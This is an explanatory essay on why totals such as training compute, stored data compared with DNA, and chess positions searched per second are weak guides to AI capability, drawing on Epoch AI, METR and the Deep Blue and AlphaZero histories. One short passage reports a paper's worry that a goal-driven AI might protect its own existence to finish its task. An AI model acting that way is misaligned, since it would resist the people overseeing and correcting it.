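# When totals of data, computing power and parameters mislead about AI progress

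## What the totals count and what a forecast asks of them

Researchers, companies and governments often describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by a single large number, such as the amount of data the world stores or the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Such a number is a *total*, a sum over many unlike things. *Capability* is what an AI system can do, as measured by tests or real tasks. Forecasts tend to start from totals because nobody can test a system that does not exist yet, but a planned data centre already has a size and a planned training run has a budget. Totals come in a few units that are easy to confuse.

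### The units

A byte is eight binary digits, enough to store one letter of plain English text. Bytes measure storage space, whatever the content. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, read and write tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a collection of web pages that took up 96 gigabytes (96 billion bytes) and held about 16 billion words. This came to about 23 billion tokens, or roughly four bytes per token.

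Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the parameters according to how the attempts score.

The loss measures a model's error in pretraining. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all tokens in the text. A model that always gives the right token one chance in two has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it one chance in a hundred has a loss of 4.6, so lower is better. Some papers call the loss log-perplexity.

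A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as multiplying 3.7 by 0.2. A count of FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations done per second. A machine's advertised speed is normally its top speed. Chip makers quote several, for numbers stored at different precisions. Kaplan and colleagues report computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10^15 FLOP every second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

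### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total FLOP spent on training one model. Outsiders can estimate it for pretraining from two numbers, with a rule that goes back to Kaplan and colleagues:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes two: one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error, takes four. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains that the backward pass requires two calculations, each about the same size as the forward pass: one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values inside the model.

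For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^11) = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. A machine running continuously at 10^15 FLOP/s would take 139 days to complete the training.

The rule tends to underestimate the number of operations because it leaves out some of the work a model does in relating each token to the others around it. Kaplan and colleagues dropped that work because it was small for the models they studied. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations component by component for three of Meta's Llama 2 models and got 12% more than the rule for the smallest and 20% more for the largest. These differences hardly matter, because people compare totals in powers of ten. The parameter count can introduce a bigger error, since it should include only the parameters each token uses. The GPT-3 paper halves the count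 for a Google model called T5 because each token passes through only half of the model.

Inference compute is the FLOP a trained model uses when someone runs it, including for any reasoning it writes out before answering. Running a model takes only the forward pass, so it uses about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The 10-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10^13 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer, and a hundred times that if it works through 100,000 tokens. The training total includes none of this. Once the model has processed 600 billion tokens for its users, inference has used as much compute as pretraining.

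### Putting capability on a scale

To compare a total with capability, a researcher also needs to measure capability as a number, usually with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test tasks. A single benchmark can only distinguish models within a narrow range of ability, because weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

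The index rests on one equation, which Epoch AI borrows from the theory of school testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI is much steeper. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

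A statistical fit estimates C, D and α by finding the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. It can compare two models with no test in common, as long as other models' scores link their tests. Epoch AI then rescales the result so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Those two numbers are a convention, and the scale has no true zero, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable. The fit uses no information about training compute or release dates, so a match between the ECI and a total is not built in.

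METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on each task and averages the times of those who succeed. AI models then attempt the same tasks, several times each. For each model, METR fits a curve of the chance of success against human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

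GPT-4, released in 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes, while GPT-5's is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on each two-hour task.

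The human times are the least reliable part of the measurement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of METR's 228 tasks had no usable measurement and rely on an expert's estimate instead. A reanalysis by a blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, so the rate of growth looks much more reliable than any single horizon.

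Estimates of long horizons are even less reliable. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Why the spacing is partly a choice

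Both scales put models in a believable order. How far apart the models sit depends partly on assumptions that the test results cannot settle.

For the ECI, the assumption is the S-shaped curve in its equation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, also reports results for a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores just as well. But the two curves give different sizes for the same improvement. A rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark and a rise from 88% to 95% are equal gains in capability on the S-curve, while on the straight line the first is worth about three times the second. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that holds only if the assumed curve is right. The choice of benchmarks also has a modest effect. When Ho and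 colleagues refitted the scale a hundred times on random selections of benchmarks, the yearly gain at the frontier mostly stayed within about a fifth of its usual value.

Time horizons are measured in real units, but the minutes a task takes a human don't measure how difficult it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to the relation between the two and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

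There is also the question of whether to count in hours or in doublings. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Counted in hours, that one step is bigger than everything AI had achieved up to Opus 4.5. Counted in doublings it is one and a quarter. (The uncertainty on the 12 hours runs from 5.3 to 66, so the step may also have been close to nothing.)

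When the ECI launched, five points on it corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. A straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve on METR's chart can therefore describe the same series of models, and someone who calls progress steady may agree on the facts with someone who calls it explosive.

### From a total to a date

Forecasters who rely on a total assume that it grows at a known rate and that capability follows it. They conclude that a capability will arrive on the date when the total reaches a certain size.

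The known rates come from records such as Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which in November 2026 put the growth of training compute for leading language models at 5× a year since 2020. If a forecaster believes that some ability needs a hundred times the compute of today's largest training run, the wait at that rate is 2.9 years. If the true requirement is ten times higher, the date slips by only 1.4 years. Much of the method's appeal is that a very rough guess about the amount still gives a usable date. It works less well when growth is slower. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing at 2.5× a year, and at that rate the same tenfold mistake delays the date by 2.5 years. In 2023 it was growing at roughly 6× a year, so a forecaster who assumed that rate would continue would have overestimated later computing power, even if they were right about how much the ability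 needed.

It is harder to show that capability follows the total, but there is decent evidence for it under narrow conditions. Ho and colleagues studied families of Llama models that share a recipe, meaning everything about how a model is trained except its scale. For each family they fitted a line in which multiplying training compute by a given factor adds a fixed amount of capability. On their original scale, where GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, the average slope implies that a fivefold increase in compute adds about 0.27 units. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. On these figures, growth in training compute explains about half of the progress, and better recipes explain most of the rest. The split is uncertain because the slope rests on three families of four models each, and using one family's slope instead of another's changes compute's share from about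 a third to nearly three fifths.

The inference can fail in four ways.

A total may count capacity instead of use. A data centre's FLOP/s figure is how fast its chips could compute, even if some of them sit idle. At 40% of the machine's top speed, the 139-day training run above would take almost a year.

A total may add unlike units. Kaplan and colleagues' 96 gigabytes of text held 16 billion words. About twenty high-definition films would take up the same space and add the same amount to a total measured in bytes.

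Some totals leave out inputs that matter. Training compute usually covers only the final training run. Ho and colleagues point out that this omits the compute spent on synthetic data, which is training text that other models wrote, and on the larger model when a developer trains a small model to imitate a big one. The small model then appears to have needed less compute than it did. The total also leaves out inference compute, even when a model owes much of its score to long reasoning.

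Finally, the capability gained from a given total may change, just as a litre of petrol takes a new car further than it took one built in 1970. A more complete count can add a missing input, but it can't correct for this change, because each FLOP now yields more capability than it used to. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall at all to fiftyfold. Some researchers try to correct for this by multiplying training compute by a factor for better recipes, and call the product effective compute. The relationship between compute and capability can also shift abruptly. In Epoch AI's figures, training compute has a single growth rate since 2020, while the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before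 answering. The rate for models without such reasoning is 6 points a year.

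## The world's stored data compared with DNA

Bytes are the least selective of these units, but researchers have used a total in bytes to argue about the future of AI. In 2016 two biologists and a communication researcher compared the world's digital storage with the DNA in every living cell. They concluded that life on Earth was going through an evolutionary transition in which AI would play a large part. Their figure for digital storage came from an inventory that one of them, Martin Hilbert, had compiled with the information scientist Priscila López.

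### An inventory of sixty technologies

Hilbert and López estimated how much information humanity could store, communicate and compute, and how fast each amount grew between 1986 and 2007. They published their first results in *Science* in 2011. *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) explains their method and describes 60 kinds of technology and more than 1,100 sources. The storage technologies range from books, vinyl records and X-ray films to hard disks, DVDs and chip cards. For each kind, they multiplied the number of devices in the world by the capacity of one device, then added up the results.

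Hilbert and López needed a common unit to add the capacity of vinyl records to that of hard disks, and they chose the "optimally compressed" byte. Compression removes whatever the receiver could work out anyway. If two frames of a film are identical, the second adds no information. In the second part of the article, Hilbert and López give the example of one megabyte of disk space filled with video. In 1986 people stored video uncompressed, and the best software of 2007 could have shrunk it to a sixtieth of its size, so the megabyte counts as 0.017 optimally compressed megabytes. Typical software of 1993 compressed video twentyfold, so the same megabyte counts as 20/60, or 0.33. By 2007 it counts as a full megabyte, because the same disk space holds sixty times as much video as it did in 1986.

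Measured this way, the world's storage grew from 2.6 exabytes in 1986 to 309 exabytes in 2007, or about 25% a year. (An exabyte is 10^18 bytes. The 2011 paper had 295 exabytes, the figure USC Today reported at the time.)

The 309 exabytes are the total capacity of the devices. Hilbert and López could not estimate how much data the devices actually held, because nobody had statistics on how full the world's hard disks were. Where they could compare capacity with use, the gap was large. Adjusting the world's general-purpose computing power for the hours people spent at their machines reduced it to 6–9% of the total. The average internet subscriber used the full speed of the connection for the equivalent of nine minutes a day.

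The total also includes copies. An earlier project at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to count only new and original information and arrived at 2–3 exabytes for 1999. Hilbert and López found 54 exabytes of storage capacity for 2000. They gave up on originality because they had no workable definition of it. A new rock song, for example, might be unique or might just rearrange the chords G, C and D. They also argued that if somebody keeps a copy, it is presumably useful to them. Their compression removes repetition within a file but not between files, so two copies of a film on one disk count twice. In 2012, they could only imagine finding out how much was unique, by putting all the world's files on one giant disk and running a program that looked for matches.

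The total also doesn't measure what information is worth, as Hilbert and López say. They estimate that one minute of television carries as much information as about 12 million written words, or more than a hundred novels, because it would take that many words to describe every change of colour on the screen.

### The argument from DNA

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, describe the history of life as a series of changes in how living things store and copy information. RNA gave way to DNA, single cells combined into bodies, and humans added language, writing and printing. They argue that digital information is the next step, and that it might compete with biological life or fuse with it into a larger unit, with each part doing what it is good at.

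For the comparison, Gillings and colleagues extrapolated the inventory to 2014 and got 5 zettabytes (5 × 10^21 bytes) of digital storage. DNA consists of units called base pairs. Each takes one of four forms and so holds two bits, which means four base pairs make a byte. All the DNA in all the cells on Earth comes to 1.3 × 10^37 bytes. They expected digital storage to match that in about 110 years if it kept growing at 30–38% a year. Their abstract describes the two amounts as already of "similar magnitude", which is hard to reconcile with their own numbers because the DNA total is more than two million billion times larger.

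The wait follows from the two amounts and the growth rate g:

years to crossover = ln(1.3 × 10^37 / 5 × 10^21) / ln(1 + g)

With g at 38%, this gives 110 years, so the published date of 2124 assumes the fastest growth in their range. At 30%, the wait is 135 years. At the 25% a year that Hilbert and López measured between 1986 and 2007, it is 159 years, which moves the crossover to 2173. Recent growth looks closer to the slow end of these rates. *Flying Blind* (Larini, 2026), a presentation by the chief executive of the market research company IDC, puts the data generated worldwide at 6.9 petabytes (6.9 × 10^15 bytes) per second in 2025 and 17.1 in 2029. That is also growth of about 25% a year, although it describes new data, not storage.

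The DNA total comes from Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*. For plants, they divided published estimates of total mass by the mass of a typical cell to get the number of cells, then multiplied by the size of the average genome, the full set of DNA in a cell. For bacteria and similar simple organisms, they started from an estimate of 5 × 10^30 cells, each with about 3.2 million base pairs. Plants hold about two thirds of the total, and these simple organisms hold most of the rest. Animals, including humans, together hold less than 1%.

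Landenmark and colleagues estimate the total at 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, plus or minus 3.6 × 10^37. A separate calculation based on the carbon in living things gave 5.9 × 10^37. The uncertainty hardly affects the crossover date, because at 38% annual growth even a tenfold error in the DNA estimate moves it by only seven years.

It matters much more whether such growth can last for a century. Landenmark and colleagues estimate that all that DNA weighs about 50 billion tonnes. DNA stores information far more densely than any hard disk, so storing the same amount of data on today's devices would take vastly more material. Gillings and colleagues concede that continued growth will need more energy or a major technical advance.

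A later comparison used flows instead of stocks. Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, estimated how much information bacteria and similar cells pass to each other by chemical signals:

7 × 10^29 cells × 6 neighbours × 0.004 (share signalling at any moment) × 0.0001 bits per second ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 bits per second

Internet traffic in 2017 was 3.8 × 10^14 bits per second and growing at 26% a year. If that growth continued, the internet would overtake the cells around 2113. Lingam and colleagues call this an order-of-magnitude exercise and warn that the last two factors are poorly known. Some experiments with the bacterium *E. coli* found signalling rates a hundred times higher than the one they chose, and a rate that high would delay the crossover by 20 years.

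They point out that their date is close to the date for storage. This match is weaker support than it seems because the two calculations assume different growth rates. If storage also grew at 26% a year, it would not catch up with DNA until about 2168.

### Replication and selection

Besides comparing quantities, Gillings and colleagues argue that digital information behaves like a biological replicator. Computers copy it with far fewer errors than cells make when copying DNA. Some of it spreads at the expense of the rest. People share one message until it reaches millions and leave another as a single copy, and computer viruses compete with antivirus software with little human involvement. Programs can recombine information from anywhere on the network. Digital information also affects the world, much as genes affect a body, when algorithms set prices, trade shares or control brakes and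 power grids.

Gillings and colleagues worry about AI systems that make very good decisions in pursuit of aims that differ from human values. Such a system might protect its own existence, even without being conscious, simply because it could not finish its task otherwise. They also describe a cooperative outcome, and cite people's everyday dependence on digital technology as early evidence of it.

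The paper's argument about digital replicators is stronger than its comparison of stored data with DNA, and does not depend on it. A digital replicator would be just as important if stored data took another thousand years to exceed the information in DNA. The paper's own history of transitions suggests this, since writing and printing transformed the planet while holding a negligible share of its information. The paper gives an encyclopedia of about 100 million words as the upper end of what human culture stored in one work, while the largest genomes have more than 100 billion base pairs.

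If stored data kept growing after 2014 at the rates in the paper, the world's DNA still held roughly a hundred trillion times as much information as digital storage in 2025. By then AI models could already complete software tasks that take skilled people hours, so their abilities did not depend on stored data coming close to the quantity of DNA.

### Copies on both sides

The total amount of DNA is a poor measure of complexity or intelligence because most of it is repetition. Almost every cell in a body carries the same genome. Hilbert and López estimate that the DNA in all the cells of one adult comes to about 10^22 bytes, which is more than all the digital storage of 2014. Gillings and colleagues instead count one genome per person, which gives 10^19 bytes for all of humanity, or a five-hundredth of that storage. Human DNA therefore exceeds the digital storage of 2014 only if the copies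 in each person's cells are counted.

Landenmark and colleagues defend counting every base pair as unique. They argue that two organisms with identical DNA still interact separately with their surroundings, and that a species needs a minimum number of members to survive. This is reasonable for measuring how much is going on in the biosphere, but not for measuring how much there is to learn from, because a second identical copy contains nothing new.

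Even the size of a single genome is a poor guide to an organism's complexity. Biologists call the amount of DNA in one set of chromosomes the C-value, and in 1971 C. A. Thomas named its failure to match complexity the C-value paradox. *The Case for Junk DNA* (Palazzo and Gregory, 2014) compares humans with pufferfish and onions. The largest known genome belongs to a small fern from New Caledonia (Guinness World Records, *Largest genome*), and the largest known animal genome belongs to the marbled lungfish (Scientific American, *Tiny Fern Has World's Largest Genome*).

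| Organism | Base pairs (billions) | Compared with human |
|---|---|---|
| Pufferfish | 0.4 | one eighth |
| Human | 3.2 | 1 |
| Onion | 16 | 5 times |
| Marbled lungfish | 130 | 40 times |
| Fork fern *Tmesipteris oblanceolata* | 160 | 50 times |

Genomes vary in size largely because some stretches of DNA insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. According to the review *Selfish genetic elements*, the Norway spruce and the small weed *Arabidopsis* both have around 30,000 genes, but copied elements have made the spruce's genome about 100 times larger. Palazzo and Gregory report that such elements make up between half and two thirds of human DNA, and that most of them are broken by mutation. They estimate that at most about 10% of the human genome does anything for the organism. That figure is disputed. The ENCODE project assigned a "biochemical function" to 80% of the genome, and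 its critics replied that its definition of function was far too loose.

Digital data is also repetitive. Larini says that only one tenth of the data generated is original content. IDC counted 64.2 zettabytes created or copied in 2020, but less than 2% of that was kept into 2021, according to Digitalisation World's *Data storage crisis ahead?*. Most of the rest existed only while somebody watched or used it.

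### How much of the data trains a model

AI developers use a tiny part of the world's data. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. At about 4 bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes of text, enough to fill a few large hard disks. IDC's rate for 2025 adds up to about 218 zettabytes over the year, so the training text is about 3 parts in 10 billion of one year's data. A training set ten times larger would be about 3 parts in a billion.

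The world had enough storage space for a language model's training text decades before it had the text in digital form or the computing power to train on it, so a lack of space was not what held language models back. The world's 2.6 exabytes of storage capacity in 1986 could have held Llama 3's training text about 43,000 times over, although nearly all of that capacity was paper, film, tape and other analogue material.

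For language models, a more useful total is the amount of text people have written and made public. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates this amount, starting with the web pages that search engines can find. Google's index has about 250 billion pages, and an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the paper gives a central estimate of 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

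In bytes, 510 trillion tokens is about 2 petabytes. At IDC's rate the world generates that much data in a third of a second.

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens and its video to about 1,350 trillion. Video takes up far more bytes than text, but it is less than three times as large when measured in these tokens, which reflect what a model might learn from it. The researchers concluded that images and video would not be enough to prevent a shortage. Private messages and closed social media platforms hold perhaps another 2,000 trillion tokens, but using them would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half and would be a serious breach of privacy.

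### Quality, repetition and synthetic text

Much of the work of turning the raw stock into usable text consists of removing copies. To build a training set, *CuraWeb* (2026) started with 184.9 billion English web documents that the public archive Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2024. A program computed a digital fingerprint for each document and kept one document per fingerprint, which left 41.4 billion. More than three quarters of the collection was therefore exact duplicates, many of them presumably the same page collected again in a later year. This is a small version of the matching program that Hilbert and López could only imagine, but it misses near-copies because changing a single character changes the fingerprint.

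Developers then filter for quality. Villalobos and colleagues consider one dataset higher quality than another if a model trained on the same amount of it performs better. In one experiment they cite, Marion and colleagues (2023) got their best results after cutting a sample of Common Crawl to a tenth of its size. Adding the rest seemed to help no more than repeating the best part. From this and similar work, Villalobos and colleagues judge that developers can train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance.

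Repeating good text in training partly makes up for what filtering removes. A model still learns from a second and third pass over the same text, though less each time, and Villalobos and colleagues allow for up to a fivefold gain. For the language model *K2-V2* (2025), developers filtered and deduplicated 99 snapshots of the web, then set apart a high-quality subset of 695 billion words so that they could repeat it more often.

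With both adjustments, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data*, a summary of the revised paper, gives a usable stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This stock was twenty times the size of Llama 3's training set. Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, a rate that would close the gap in about three and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues therefore expected the largest training runs to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

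Like the DNA crossover, the date forecast by Villalobos and colleagues comes from extrapolating a total, but it is much better supported. Their total counts data that developers use and is adjusted for quality and duplication, and they extrapolate over years instead of a century. Their claim is also narrower. They predict when public human text will run short, and they say explicitly that AI progress need not stop then. Quantity still matters, because they found that careful data selection usually helps less than tripling the amount of data.

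The obvious way to get more text is to have models write it. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024. That is about three times the text in Llama 3's training set each year, so text is no longer scarce in volume. But models trained repeatedly on their own output tend to lose the variety of human writing and produce less realistic text. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Models can also rewrite existing web pages. *RePro* (2025) describes training a model to do this by rewarding it for both the quality of the new text and its faithfulness to the original.

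Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. The company's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic data alone. Villalobos and colleagues were less sure in 2024 that the method would work for ordinary language, where a computer usually can't check the answers.

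## Positions searched per second in computer chess

The world's stored data was a poor guide to AI partly because most of it has nothing to do with any AI system. In computer chess, the number of positions a program examines each second measures work on the task itself. Capability is also unusually easy to measure well, because programs can play each other thousands of times. For about two decades, this count predicted playing strength well enough to forecast within a few years when a program would beat the human world champion. After that, programs with low counts began to beat programs with high ones.

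### What a chess program searches

Claude Shannon outlined the standard design for chess programs in 1949, and Hsu (1999) explains it in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*. The program tries each of its legal moves, then each reply, then each answer to the reply, down to a fixed number of plies, where a ply is one move by one side. At the end of every line, an evaluation function scores the position, roughly by how many pawns ahead the program is. The program then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest score among the positions that can follow if it is the program's turn, or the lowest if it is the opponent's, because a good opponent will choose that one.

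A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so searching every move would multiply the work by about 35 for each extra ply. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this work by letting the program skip the remaining replies to a bad move once it has found one that refutes it. If the program tends to try the best moves first, it can search about twice as deep for the same effort, and each extra ply multiplies the work by roughly the square root of 35, or about six. Searching four plies deeper still takes about a thousand times as many positions, and a machine ten times faster searches only about 1.3 plies deeper.

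Besides searching faster, chess programs can see further by extending selected lines of play. Quiescence search continues past the fixed depth while captures are available, so that the program doesn't stop to count pieces halfway through an exchange of queens. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with this feature played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. The feature increased the number of positions searched two to four times, compared with up to a thousand times for four extra plies.

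### Belle against itself

In 1977 Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories began building Belle, a computer that only played chess. By 1980 it examined 160,000 positions per second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. To measure how much searching deeper improved its play, Thompson had Belle play against itself, with one side searching more moves ahead than the other.

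Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent should score 76%, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results of the Belle experiments. In 1982, each extra ply was worth an average of 246 rating points across 100 games at depths of 3 to 8 plies. A second experiment in 1983, with 300 games at 4 to 9 plies, gave 217. Other researchers later repeated the test with four more programs and got between 195 and 232.

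These averages are less precise than they look, because each pairing of two depths in the Belle experiments had only 20 games. By Heinz's formula, a score of 15 out of 20 is consistent with a true advantage of anywhere from about 40 to 480 points. Heinz therefore ran 14,650 games between versions of a commercial program, Fritz 6. Searching seven plies instead of six was worth 169 points, but searching twelve instead of eleven was worth only 84. As depth increased, the deeper version lost about as often but won less and drew more, with draws rising from 30% of games to 52%. Extra depth clearly brings diminishing returns, though the decline is gradual enough to extrapolate over a few plies.

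### From Belle to Deep Blue

At 200 points per ply and six times the work per ply, a tenfold increase in speed is worth about 250 points. The team that built IBM's Deep Blue planned with a more cautious 200, according to Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. (Their lead author is Neil Thompson of MIT, not Belle's designer.)

Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, had wanted to see what would happen if a machine like Belle became a thousand times faster. Under the planning rule, that speed-up adds 600 rating points. Belle played at the level of an American master, a rating of about 2,200, so the faster machine would reach about 2,800, roughly the rating of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Ken Thompson recalled in 2005 that his rough estimate in the early 1980s was 12 or 13 plies for a world-class machine. Belle reached eight, and a thousandfold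 speed-up adds four, for a total of 12.

To predict a date, forecasters had to guess when such a machine would exist. In February 1990, Compute!'s *Deep Thought* reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted a computer would be world champion within four years. Later that year Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who had built Deep Blue's predecessor Deep Thought, published a graph that many readers took as a forecast of a 3,200 rating by 1992. In a 1996 Scientific American interview, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, team member Murray Campbell objected that the team's article had attached careful conditions to the trend. His colleague Tan admitted that the project had taken longer than expected.

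Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997. Its 480 chess chips sustained a speed of 200 million positions per second, 1,250 times Belle's, and it searched about 12 plies deep, or up to 40 along lines of forced moves. Predictions made in 1990 had put the win three to five years too early. Kasparov's own forecast was much less accurate. In January 1988 a journalist asked him whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Deep Thought beat one that same year.

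Speed alone had not been enough, however. An earlier version of Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games of their 1996 match, but by then he had found its weaknesses, and he won the last two. For the rematch, the team put chess knowledge ahead of speed. To do this, they passed up software work that, according to Hsu, could have made the machine two to four times faster, a gain worth 60 to 120 points by the team's rule.

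Counting positions avoided disagreement over which unit of computation to use. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a company history, gives the machine's speed as 11.38 billion FLOP/s. Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to process one position as the chips did, which makes 200 million positions per second equivalent to up to 8 trillion instructions per second, about 700 times IBM's figure.

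### AlphaZero against Stockfish

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) reported that DeepMind's self-taught AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero uses a neural network in place of a handwritten evaluation function. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search concentrates mostly on moves that the network rates highly, and shifts its focus as later positions turn out better or worse.

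AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second, half as many as Belle did in 1980, while Stockfish examined 70 million. By the Deep Blue team's rule, a disadvantage of that size lowers a program's rating by about 590 points, so AlphaZero should have scored 3% of the available game points instead of the 64% it achieved.

Chess experts objected to the conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, said in a statement printed in Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* that giving both programs exactly one minute per move kept Stockfish from saving time for critical positions, an ability its programmers had worked hard to develop. He added that the Stockfish version was a year old and ran 64 parallel searches, far more than anyone had tested properly, with too little memory for storing positions it had already examined. The grandmaster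 Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had much more powerful hardware. He also pointed out, in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, that Stockfish needs an opening book, a library of prepared first moves, to play its best.

DeepMind answered most of the criticism of its earlier match between AlphaZero and Stockfish with a longer one. Silver, Hubert and colleagues described it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science* in December 2018. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. According to ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last*, Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, with tables of solved endgames and 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions, up from one gigabyte in the earlier match. AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost 6, which is 57% of the points.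 It also won further matches against a newer Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book.

In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero searched 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish searched 60 million. AlphaZero still won when DeepMind cut its thinking time to a tenth of Stockfish's, which left it searching about one ten-thousandth as many positions. Stockfish came out ahead only when it had thirty times as long as AlphaZero, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. Under these conditions, one position examined by AlphaZero was worth between 10,000 and 30,000 examined by Stockfish.

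Nakamura's point about hardware still has some merit. Running a neural network on a position takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish 8's evaluation did. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, which Stockfish cannot use. DeepMind's own summary, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), compares each TPU to a high-end graphics card. AlphaZero may well have performed more arithmetic operations per second than Stockfish. The count of positions searched per second also leaves out training, for which 5,000 TPUs generated practice games for about nine hours. The four-TPU machine that played the match would have needed about 15 months to generate the same games.

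AlphaZero used its computing power differently, so positions per second no longer measured how much it used. It did not win with a thousandth of its opponent's computing power.

### Faster machines or better programs

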